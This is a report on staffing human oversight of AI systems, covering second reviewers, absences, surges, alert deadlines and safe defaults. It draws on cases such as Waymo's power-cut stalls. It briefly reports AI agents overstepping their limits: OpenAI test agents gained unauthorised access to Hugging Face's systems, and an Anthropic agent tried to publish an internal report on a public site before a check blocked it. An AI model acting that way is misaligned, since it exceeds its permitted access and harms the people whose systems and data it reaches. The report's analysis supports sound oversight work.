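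Her average utilisation that night might be only 10 per cent, so the staffing formula would show no problem. To find the weakness, the insurer would have to list her responsibilities for each hour of the shift and check which could require her attention at the same time. It would also have to list the alerts she depends on, decide who tells her when one is off, and find out how soon anyone would notice if she stopped watching.

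Planned maintenance is the easiest of these risks to control because the date is known. After Überlingen, the BFU recommended that the air traffic control service schedule such work at the best time for operations, plan for reserve staff and tell controllers in advance how their equipment would be affected. The insurer could do the same, or pause the agent's payments until the alert is working again.

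### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

These cases show how solo duty can contribute to harm, but not how often it does, because accident investigators rarely examine solo shifts that end safely. Zurich's controllers had worked alone on quiet nights for years before the collision.

Suppose a control centre runs 1,000 night shifts, 900 with one controller and 100 with two. Nine of the solo shifts and one of the two-person shifts end in a serious error, so the error rate is 1 per cent in both groups. Someone who read only the ten incident files would see that 90 per cent of the errors happened on solo shifts and would probably blame solo duty, although these figures give no reason to.

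A comparison of risks requires the share of working time that people spend alone as well as the share of accidents:

> relative risk = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [e ÷ (1 − e)]

Here s is the share of accidents that happen under the condition being studied, and e is the share of all working time spent under it. In the watchkeeping study, s is one third for groundings with a tired officer alone at night. The result depends entirely on e, which accident files do not contain:

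| Assumed share of sailing time with a tired officer alone at night | Implied risk of grounding, compared with other sailing time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 times as high |
| 33% | The same |
| 60% | One third as high |

A value of 60 per cent is implausible, since it is not night 60 per cent of the time. A low value seems more likely, in which case the watches were considerably more dangerous than average. But this is a judgment about shipping, not a result of the study, and even a correct ratio would not prove that being alone caused the difference, because darkness and tiredness would both contribute.

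Investigators also know the outcome when they judge the staffing. After a collision, a colleague's absence looks like an obvious weakness, though the same absence attracts no attention on an ordinary night. Their judgments about what a second controller would have done are informed opinions, because nobody can rerun the night with two on duty. Measuring the benefit of a second reviewer requires comparing similar cases with and without one.

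A clean record is not necessarily reassuring. If 1,000 solo shifts have passed without a serious failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 334 shifts, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. At that rate, a system with one solo shift every night would have about one failure a year. An insurer might accept that risk for delayed payments, but a hospital should not accept it for a potentially fatal dose.

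Organisations that use AI can collect some of the missing figures. For every shift, including the uneventful ones, they can record how many reviewers were on duty, what other roles each held, which alerts were off and which errors got through. They should then compare solo shifts with shared shifts with a similar workload and time of day. Otherwise solo duty may look safer than it is, because managers tend to leave people alone when they expect little to happen.

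## Deciding whether to add a second reviewer

An organisation that worries about reviewers working alone may want to pair each one with a second person. This roughly doubles the cost of each review position, and the benefit depends on what the second person does.

### What the second person is for

People use "double check" for several procedures. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) offers hospitals a framework for telling them apart. An AI review team can choose between a standby reviewer, an independent second reviewer and an approver, and each protects against a different failure.

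A standby reviewer takes over when the person on duty is ill, overloaded or called away. She never sees the cases her colleague handles, so she does not catch mistakes in them.

An independent second reviewer judges every case from the original evidence without knowing the first reviewer's verdict, which protects against one person's mistakes. If the first reviewer falls ill, the second can carry on alone, but each case then gets only one review.

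An approver reads the first reviewer's decision and confirms or rejects it. This works well against dishonest or unauthorized decisions, since nobody can carry one out alone. It works less well against errors of judgment, because the approver starts from an answer that already looks reasonable.

The arrangements also take different amounts of staff time. The insurer's reviewers handle 112 claims a day at six minutes each, so an independent second review of every claim adds 11.2 hours of work a day. An approver who spends one minute on each claim adds less than two hours. A standby reviewer adds no time per claim, but she needs training and regular practice.

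An organisation can easily hire a backup reviewer and assume it also has a check on the first reviewer's decisions. The Zurich control centre had a standby controller on the night of the Überlingen collision, but nobody was checking the decisions of the controller on duty.

### How many errors an independent check catches

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second misses 20 per cent of the errors the first missed, so 4 per cent of all errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both.

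In practice, an error that fools one person is more likely to fool the other. A correlation, r, expresses how far their misses overlap. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. If each misses a share m, then:

> share of errors both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent of errors.

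| Correlation between misses | Errors both reviewers miss | Extra errors the second reviewer catches, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 4 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the benefit of the second reviewer, who costs the same either way.

These figures apply when one objection is enough to stop a decision. If both reviewers have to object, two people whose misses are unrelated stop only 64 per cent of errors, which is worse than the 80 per cent that one reviewer stops alone. But letting either reviewer stop a decision produces more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 10 per cent of correct decisions, and their false alarms are unrelated, together they hold up 19 per cent. A staffing plan should also include time for someone to settle the reviewers' disagreements.

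An organisation can estimate the correlation by having both reviewers look, without conferring, for the same set of errors it already knows about. If each misses 10 of 50 errors, including six that both miss, the joint miss rate is 12 per cent and the correlation is 0.5. The estimate is rough, because six out of 50 is compatible with a true joint miss rate from about 5 to 24 per cent.

### Why two reviewers miss the same errors

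Two reviewers may miss the same error because they were trained the same way. If the insurer's two reviewers learned the job from the same colleague, and she never mentioned that one hospital lists its deposit twice, neither will look for it. A plausible but wrong recommendation from the AI system can also mislead both of them. A reviewer who sees her colleague's verdict may look mainly for reasons to agree with it, and each may work less carefully because she expects the other to catch anything serious.

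In research for NASA, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested whether working with a partner reduces automation bias. They had 144 students fly a simple simulator, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but failed to announce six of them and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges were always right.

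On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If the partners had checked the instructions independently, and either could have stopped a mistake, the pairs should have followed fewer than two wrong instructions.

Other experiments in the same research suggest why. People without the aid missed almost none of the events that it failed to announce, so the aid seems to have caused most of the misses among people who used it. In written scenarios that stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were, 70 students generally followed whichever was more reliable. This suggests that people in the simulator didn't look at the gauges, rather than that they looked but trusted the aid more. A partner adds no protection if they don't look at the gauges either.

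The two people in each pair were far from independent reviewers. They shared a display, only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve. The results apply best to colleagues who watch one AI system together while doing other work. In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a parallel experiment with professional pilots that also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo crews for comparison, so it could not show whether a pilot alone would have done worse.

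A short explanation of both types of error helped the students more than a partner did. Students who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but the explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect.

*Social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort in a group, may explain some overlap between reviewers' misses. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that loafing is particularly likely when people see little value in a task or when a co-worker is performing very well. Both conditions are common when an AI system is usually right and the other reviewer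 is experienced.

A manager can find out whether this is happening by recording each person's results separately. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) studied loafing among people who monitored an automated process, including some pairs who knew that the researchers would evaluate only the team's performance. At the insurer, each reviewer should have her own record of the known errors she catches, because a joint score would hide one person's lack of effort if the other was careful.

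### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals have long used second checks, particularly before a nurse gives a high-risk medicine. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of the practice, only three of them randomised. They found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer medication errors or less harm than single checking. Most of the studies that compared the two did not define independent checking or examine whether nurses had done it.

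A second check can find errors. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites studies in community pharmacies in which double checks found errors in 2.6 to 4.2 per cent of cases, about half of them potentially significant. These figures don't show how many errors both people missed, or whether one person with more time would have found as many.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital. Most double checks were "primed", meaning that the first nurse told the second something that could influence her check. Errors were no less frequent or severe with these checks than with single checking. Nurses were not randomly assigned to a method, so differences between the cases could have hidden a benefit. Still, we would expect this result if the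 two nurses largely missed the same errors.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US charity, agrees that good studies are scarce but disagrees about what hospitals should do. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* defends the judicious use of independent checks. This is a reasonable position for medicines that can kill, because weak evidence of a benefit is not good evidence that there is none.

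The exact error rates don't carry over to AI review, which usually takes more judgment than comparing a syringe with a prescription. The warning about primed checks probably still applies, because an approver who reads both the AI system's recommendation and a colleague's reasons is primed more than the second nurse was.

### Can an extra safeguard make things worse?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He described three ways this could happen, each with a counterpart in AI review.

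In Sagan's first mechanism, the common-mode error, one cause defeats several safeguards together, or an added safeguard brings down the others. An extra guard, for example, is one more person who could help an attacker from inside. An extra reviewer needs a login that can release payments, and someone could steal or misuse that login. The second mechanism, "social shirking", is the same reduced effort that psychologists observe in groups. The third, "overcompensation", means people take greater risks because they feel protected. The insurer might let its AI system approve payments of £50,000 instead of £5,000 because two people now check them, and its errors might then cost more than before.

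In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn accepts that such effects are real and adds that a larger force could weaken guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. But he replies that the argument shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that adding guards would fail to bring a substantial benefit. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Because the simulation was built from Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they can produce the effect but doesn't measure how often it occurs in real guard forces.

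Bunn's reply also seems right for AI review. The insider problem is smaller there because most errors in a review queue are accidental, whereas nuclear guards face deliberate attackers. An organisation can also limit overcompensation by keeping the system's permissions unchanged when it adds a reviewer.

### Removing one of two pilots

Aviation offers a rare case of a regulator studying what would be lost by removing a second person. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research and concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants further research and new technology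 before it recommends the change.

*Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assesses the risks of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) and single-pilot operations (SiPOs). The researchers found no adequate technical or procedural substitute for cross-checking, one of the second pilot's contributions. In a simulator, one pilot who was alone during a medical emergency initially made an error in choosing an airport to divert to. The crew corrected it after the resting pilot returned.

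The second pilot also notices when the first becomes ill. A simulation study suggested that this takes 90 seconds on average. Existing sensors are less accurate, partly because a colleague can notice sweating or illogical actions and ask what is wrong. A sleeping pilot provides neither form of protection and is slow to take over, since grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. A reviewer woken by an alert at night may have the same problem.

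Some results were more favourable to flying alone. Pilots rated their workload during cruise as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting when it began. But the experiment had few participants, and crews struggled to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. Manufacturers had also not shared details of the systems they planned to use. The research therefore does not establish whether a better cockpit could replace the second pilot.

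An earlier experiment by NASA and the FAA tested 36 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that it used a present-day cockpit without new technology. ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* reports that workload rose significantly when one pilot flew alone. ALPA is a pilots' union that campaigns against smaller crews. Six of the seven scenarios involved something going wrong, so the result is weak evidence about quiet flights.

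These findings, like the lessons of Überlingen, apply best to live monitoring of AI agents, but EASA's burden of proof also suits a review queue. An organisation that wants to remove a second reviewer should list everything that reviewer does and show what will replace each part. Uber, for example, replaced its second operators' note-taking with a tablet but did not replace the second person watching the road.

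### When a second review is worth the time

For errors that cost money, a short calculation gives a starting point. A second review pays for itself if:

> error rate × extra share of errors caught × cost of a missed error > cost of the second review

Suppose one in ten of the insurer's reviewed claims contains an error, the second reviewer catches an extra 8 per cent of errors, and six minutes of her time cost £4. The second review is worth it if a missed error costs more than £500 on average. If the reviewers' misses were unrelated, she would catch an extra 16 per cent and the threshold would fall to £250. If she caught an extra 8 per cent but only one claim in 100 contained an error, the threshold would be £5,000.

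The formula works poorly for deaths, wrongful arrests or lost homes because they have no agreed price. In those cases, an organisation can decide whether to add a second reviewer based on how severe the error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how long the decision can wait.

| Example of an error | Can someone undo it? | How long can the decision wait? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
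| An expense claim pays £60 too much | Yes | Days | One reviewer, with later checks of a sample |
| A claimant loses a month's benefit | Yes, if someone notices quickly | Days | One reviewer, and a second review before the missed payment |
| An insurer sends £80,000 to a fraudster | Probably not | Hours | Two independent reviews, with payment only if both agree |
| An AI agent deletes the only copy of patient records | No | Seconds | Block the action until two people have approved it separately |

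The last example can become much easier to handle if the organisation changes the software so that the agent has to wait for permission before deleting anything. Two reviewers can then take ten minutes each. Without that change, a second person watching the agent would have only seconds to notice the deletion, and the case of Uber's operator shows how little that may help. When an action cannot wait, as with a moving vehicle, the second person must watch continuously and have her own means of stopping it.

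This rule is a judgment, since the hospital and aviation studies don't establish a threshold for adding a reviewer. EU law already requires a second reviewer for some uses, such as checking matches from remote biometric identification.

An approver is worth adding where the main worry is fraud or someone exceeding their authority. She should be comfortable disagreeing with the first reviewer. In serious airline incidents between 2000 and 2020, the captain was usually flying and the junior pilot monitoring. This may be because junior pilots hesitate to challenge captains, though captains may simply have been flying more often. An organisation can reduce the risk of such hesitation by letting the junior reviewer record her verdict first.

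### Cheaper options for a very small team

A small team can reserve second reviews for decisions that nobody can reverse. If six of the insurer's 112 daily claims involve large payments to new bank accounts, reviewing only those twice takes 36 minutes a day, compared with 11.2 hours for all 112. The insurer should define the category in advance by features such as the amount and the type of account. If the AI system selects the claims for second review, a claim it badly misjudges may never get one.

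Even a sole reviewer can judge claims blind, which costs less than a second salary. She reads the evidence and records her verdict before the software shows its recommendation, and any difference between the two prompts a closer look. This removes one cause of shared errors, because the recommendation cannot influence her recorded verdict. Blind review takes longer than checking a ready-made answer, so the insurer might use it only for its six irreversible claims and a random sample of the rest. With two reviewers, the software should also hide each reviewer's verdict from the other until both have finished.

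Having a sole reviewer recheck her own work is a weaker substitute for a second reviewer. Patient Safety Solutions points out that people struggle to find their own errors, partly because they look for confirmation of what they already believe.

A trained deputy from another team can provide cover and occasional second reviews. The council could release Lund from her usual job for half a day a week to review fraud alerts, for which Osei has no deputy. Lund would need her own login, authority to stop a decision, and regular practice on real cases. Because her background is different, she may question habits that Osei's team takes for granted, but she would lose some of that advantage if Osei taught her everything.

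Two organisations with one reviewer each can also check each other's hardest cases. Suppose two neighbouring councils each send the other five irreversible decisions a week, at half an hour per case. Each reviewer spends two and a half hours a week on the other's cases and gets a second opinion from someone with different training and a different manager. If both councils use the same software, they should hide its recommendation from the second reviewer, or both reviewers may make the same mistake. The councils would also need an agreement that covers sharing personal data and names who decides when the reviewers disagree.

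## Planning for surges, absences and unanswered alerts

When one of the insurer's two reviewers is away, 14 claims arrive each hour but the other reviewer can handle only ten, so 32 of the day's 112 claims are left over. If the insurer also keeps to the cap of 45 claims per reviewer, 67 are left.

The backlog outlasts the absence:

> time to clear a backlog = cases waiting ÷ (cases finished per hour − cases arriving per hour)

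When both reviewers are back, the queue shrinks by six claims an hour, so they need 5 hours 20 minutes to clear a backlog of 32. A week's absence leaves 160 claims, which take more than three working days to clear. During those days the reviewers have no spare time and are most tempted to rush.

### How often a small team is short of people

The staffing calculation gave the insurer 2.5 people for two seats, which puts two people at their desks on average. The average does not show how often fewer than two turn up. Suppose each reviewer is away on 20 per cent of working days, because of leave, illness, training or other duties, and that one person's absence has no connection with another's. In a team of two, both are present on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent of days. For a team of n people who are each away on a share a of days, the formula is:

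> share of days with at least two present = 1 − aⁿ − n × (1 − a) × aⁿ⁻¹

The formula subtracts the share of days when everyone is away and the share when only one person is present. For a team of three, that leaves 1 − 0.008 − 0.096, or about 90 per cent of days, with at least two people present.

| Team size | Days with at least two present | Days a year with fewer than two (out of 250) |
|---|---|---|
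| 2 | 64% | 90 |
| 3 | 90% | 26 |
| 4 | 97% | 7 |

Adding a third person makes by far the largest difference, but she need not review full-time. A trained deputy could do other work and step in only on the 90 short-staffed days. If she is also away a fifth of the time, she would review on 72 days a year and give the insurer the same coverage as a third full-time reviewer. If the insurer adopts the cap and needs three people on duty, a team of four provides them on 82 per cent of days and a team of five on 94 per cent.

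Real absences are correlated, though. Parents want the same weeks off in the school holidays, and people who share an office catch the same flu. The formula for two reviewers missing the same errors also works for two reviewers being away on the same days. With a correlation of 0.25, the share of days when both are away doubles from 4 to 8 per cent, or from 10 to 20 days a year.

If a leave rota ensures that the two reviewers are never away together, there are no days with nobody on duty, but the share of days with only one person rises from 32 to 40 per cent. This is usually worthwhile because a slow queue is easier to manage than an unattended one. However, illness can still leave both reviewers absent on the same day.

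Annual averages also hide bad weeks. Suppose each member of a team of three is away half the time during five weeks of winter illness and less often in the rest of the year, so that the average absence is still 20 per cent. At least two people are then present on 88 per cent of days over the whole year, almost the same as before, but on only 50 per cent of days during the five bad weeks.

### Waymo's remote assistants

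Like an absence, a surge in cases leaves the people on duty with more work than they can finish. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had such a surge in December 2025. When one of its cars meets a situation its software may not be able to handle, such as an unusual road closure, it can request advice from a remote assistant. The software then decides whether to follow the advice. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously, so their work resembles answering escalations from an AI agent more than live monitoring.

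According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take a staff of nearly 370, at the 5.25 people per seat calculated earlier.

The company described its precautions in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that month. It tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and it overlaps shifts. The assistants work at four sites in the United States and the Philippines, and if one site fails, the others take over its work. All the assistants take requests from a common pool and normally answer in seconds, but each may answer only the types they are certified for.

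### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm it is safe to proceed. In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that some signals were out by noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back.

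Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Several accounts confuse stops with cars and describe 1,500 stalled cars, but one car can stop several times.

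The city's emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. One 911 dispatcher who called the company's phone line for first responders waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the line 31 times. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

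A few days later, Waymo explained the problem in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it began operating, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, which led to a backlog.

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. Staff can also now mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests from cars there. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had added a triage system for urgent problems, given its hotline staff more training and made sure that a line stays open during large events. It would not say how many extra people it had for surges. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that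 Waymo's support was adequate for "the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also requires companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company can meet this deadline during a surge only if the people who answer the phone are not also handling requests from the cars.

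### Why an average ratio fails in a surge

Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, can be more than enough on an ordinary day. Suppose each car needs an assistant 1 per cent of the time. On average, 30 cars need help at once, and if their problems are independent, the number very rarely exceeds 50.

A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. If a tenth of the 829 cars in the affected area needed help at the same time, that would be 83 cars, plus about 22 from the rest of the fleet. Seventy assistants cannot help 105 cars at once, even though the ratio of staff to vehicles has not changed. Cars waiting in the road also slow traffic, which may lead to more requests.

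The percentages in this example are invented because the real ones are not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their assistants help. Waymo also has not published how many assistants were on duty that evening, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many would have been enough.

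Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called Waymo's San Francisco stalls an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Outside experts disagree about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, said in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* that less human involvement would have been safer, because the cars could have pulled over by themselves.

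These views are compatible. A reserve of assistants who can log in within minutes would shorten a surge, but keeping enough people ready for the worst evening of the year would be expensive. Noticing a surge and calling them in also takes time. Cutting unnecessary requests helps every day, including the worst one. Whatever the size of the reserve, the cars need a safe way to wait.

An organisation that reviews other kinds of AI output can ask which single event, like the power cut, would send many cases to review at once. For the insurer, it might be a storm. If a storm adds 60 claims to the review queue in one morning, the two reviewers need ten hours to clear them on top of their normal work. With a third reviewer for the day, they need less than four.

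### Alerts at OpenAI in 2026

A person who is available to answer an alert may still make a bad decision. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A technical report OpenAI published later describes how its staff responded before and after the breach.

| Date | Human response |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents doing things that OpenAI does not allow. |
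| 27 June | After an alert, responders trace the activity to an evaluation. On-call staff advise that they do not have to stop it. |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find a serious security problem and take an internal service offline. |
| 7 July | Staff resume the cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident, which took place mainly between 11 and 13 July. |
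| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the incident and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

People had therefore noticed problems at least three times before the breach. On 27 June they investigated, found the source and let the evaluation continue. In early July they repaired the technical fault, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' actions were. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

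This looks like a failure of judgement and monitoring. OpenAI does not say how many people were on call, and nothing it has published shows that a larger team would have decided differently. A larger team might have connected the signals from May and June, or each member might have assumed that someone else had.

OpenAI's new rules mainly change what happens when responders are unsure. The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a mechanism that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

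Under the new rule, staff need a reason to continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop. The rule would probably have led to a pause that day, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real and could hardly have called the alert false. On 19 July, staff would have had to pause by about 13:03, more than four hours earlier than they did, even if they had used both half-hours in full.

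OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. A deadline has little effect if the person on call thinks the decision is someone else's. The company says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. The rules are also too new to have much of a record.

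The insurer's night reviewer could face the same choice when an alert about repeated payments might be a false alarm. A rough test is to pause if:

> probability of a real problem × cost of letting it continue > cost of a pause

If an hour's pause costs £200 in delayed payments and extra phone calls, and a real fault could cost £40,000, pausing is worthwhile if the probability of a fault exceeds 0.5 per cent. At three in the morning, few reviewers can be 99.5 per cent sure that there is no fault. A written rule for when to pause is easier to follow than a calculation, and it protects the reviewer from blame for an unnecessary pause.

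### A plan for unanswered alerts

The insurer needs to decide in advance how long an alert may wait, who answers if the reviewer does not, what the system does if nobody answers, and how much work it may do while reviewers are away.

The response deadline should depend on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a faulty payment agent could send one wrong payment of £500 every minute, and the insurer is prepared to lose at most £10,000. That allows 20 minutes from the first wrong payment. The reviewer could have the first ten minutes and her deputy the next ten, after which the agent pauses automatically. If the alert takes five minutes to appear, they have only 15 minutes between them. OpenAI's two half-hours would be too slow here, as the loss could reach £30,000, but they might be stricter than necessary for a system that drafts letters.

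A deputy needs the login, authority and practice to stand in for the reviewer, and shouldn't depend on the same equipment. If the reviewer misses one alert in 20 and the deputy one in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss one in 200. With ten alerts a week, two or three a year would still go unanswered. If both use the same phone network, its failure would raise that number, so a second means of contact may help more than a second deputy.

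Some alerts will go unanswered, so the system needs a *safe default*, an action it takes by itself when no reviewer answers in time. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes one for Aurora's driverless trucks. If a truck asks for help and no specialist replies, for whatever reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway.

The words "for whatever reason" matter because a default triggered only by a broken connection doesn't help when the connection works but every reviewer is busy. Waymo's cars are designed to find a safe place to pull over if they lose their connection to the assistants. But in its filing, Waymo blames the problems of 20 December on late answers, and cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were. (CBS News instead reported that the cars had lost their mobile connection.) A timer that starts when the system sends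 its request covers lost connections, busy reviewers and a reviewer who has fallen asleep.

Finally, the plan limits the AI system's activity when reviewers are absent. With one reviewer on duty, the insurer can send seven cases an hour to review and keep her utilisation at 70 per cent. Because 7 per cent of its decisions go to review, the system can then make 100 decisions an hour instead of 200. In live monitoring, if one person can safely watch four agents, four agents stop when she leaves and nobody replaces her.

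Surges need a similar trigger, which the insurer can calculate from the longest time a case may safely wait:

> maximum queue = cases finished per hour × longest safe wait in hours

If a claim can wait one hour, the limit is 20 claims with both reviewers present and ten with one. When the queue reaches that limit, the insurer calls the deputy or slows the system down. Without a set limit, someone has to recognise the surge and decide to act while it is happening. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and some of the traffic lights had been dark since noon.

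A limit is particularly useful for a sole reviewer. When Osei, the council's data analyst, takes two weeks off, three of her five systems have no reviewer. If the council lets the fraud alerts and job screening continue and saves the results for her, she returns to 28 hours of extra reviews. The council would do better to pause the screening, have managers read the applications, and train a deputy for the fraud alerts. Only the supplier can switch off the chatbot, so the council has to arrange that before she leaves.

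### When stopping is unsafe

Pausing is a good default for the payment agent because a delayed payment is easier to correct than a wrong one. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane, however, can block an ambulance. Pulling over is safer, but Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without human guidance. A car that asked for help because it could not find a way forward may be unable to do so.

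A default that is safe for one machine can also be unsafe when many use it at once. Hundreds of cars that park at the same time, for example, can fill a street. After suspending its service, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then returned them to their depots in waves. An organisation should consider what happens if every copy of its system uses the default at once, which is likely if a common cause has overwhelmed the reviewers.

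| System | A default that could cause harm | A safer default |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Stop immediately and wait | Leave the traffic lane, then wait |
| Software that recommends ending a benefit | Stop all payments until someone reviews the case | Continue the existing payment until someone reviews the case |
| Agent that pays insurance claims | Hold every payment, including emergency money after a flood | Hold large payments and continue small ones up to a daily limit |
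| Software that watches patients for signs of deterioration | Switch itself off | Continue and send its alarms directly to the ward |
| Agent that is moving a company's files | Stop halfway, leaving some files in neither place | Finish or undo the current step, then stop |

Each safer default still carries some risk. The council may pay a few people who are no longer eligible, and the insurer may lose some money on small claims. Each organisation has to accept these losses in advance, since nobody will be available to weigh them at the time. If neither continuing nor stopping is acceptable without a person, as with a vehicle that cannot reliably get out of traffic by itself, the system should not operate when no qualified reviewer is on duty.

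The insurer also needs to rehearse the plan. It could ask the reviewer and the deputy not to answer a test alert on a quiet night, then check that the agent pauses after 20 minutes. A second rehearsal with 60 test claims at once would show whether the queue limit works. The insurer should run both rehearsals on a copy of the system or with payments that cannot leave the company, in case the default fails.

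## Reducing the amount that people must review

A pause or a queue limit can help a team cope with an unusually busy day. If reviewers are short of time on ordinary days too, the organisation has to hire more of them or give them less to review. Some ways of cutting the workload make errors impossible or easy to undo, while others leave the errors in place and mean that people will see fewer of them.

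### Restricting what the AI system can do

The insurer could prevent its payment agent from paying more than £500 or sending money to a new bank account. Reviewers would then have no large payments from the agent to check. The limit saves little work if most claims exceed it, since employees have to settle those themselves. It also creates a new kind of error, where legitimate claims are delayed because the agent cannot pay them.

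Developers restrict coding agents by running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps mistakes away from other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. People are likely to switch off a restriction that blocks too much useful work.

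### Making actions reversible

The insurer can cancel mistaken payments if it holds each one for a day before sending it. Claude Code similarly edits files inside the user's project without asking, because developers normally keep a record of every change and can undo it. When actions can be undone, people don't have to review each one beforehand, but somebody still has to notice an error while there is time to reverse it.

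Some actions can be undone only in a technical sense. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, someone could have deleted the page, but not any copies that strangers had already made.

### Merging repeated requests

If 40 claims from the same storm raise the same question about what a policy covers, one reviewer can answer it once. That saves 39 decisions, but a wrong answer affects all 40 claimants.

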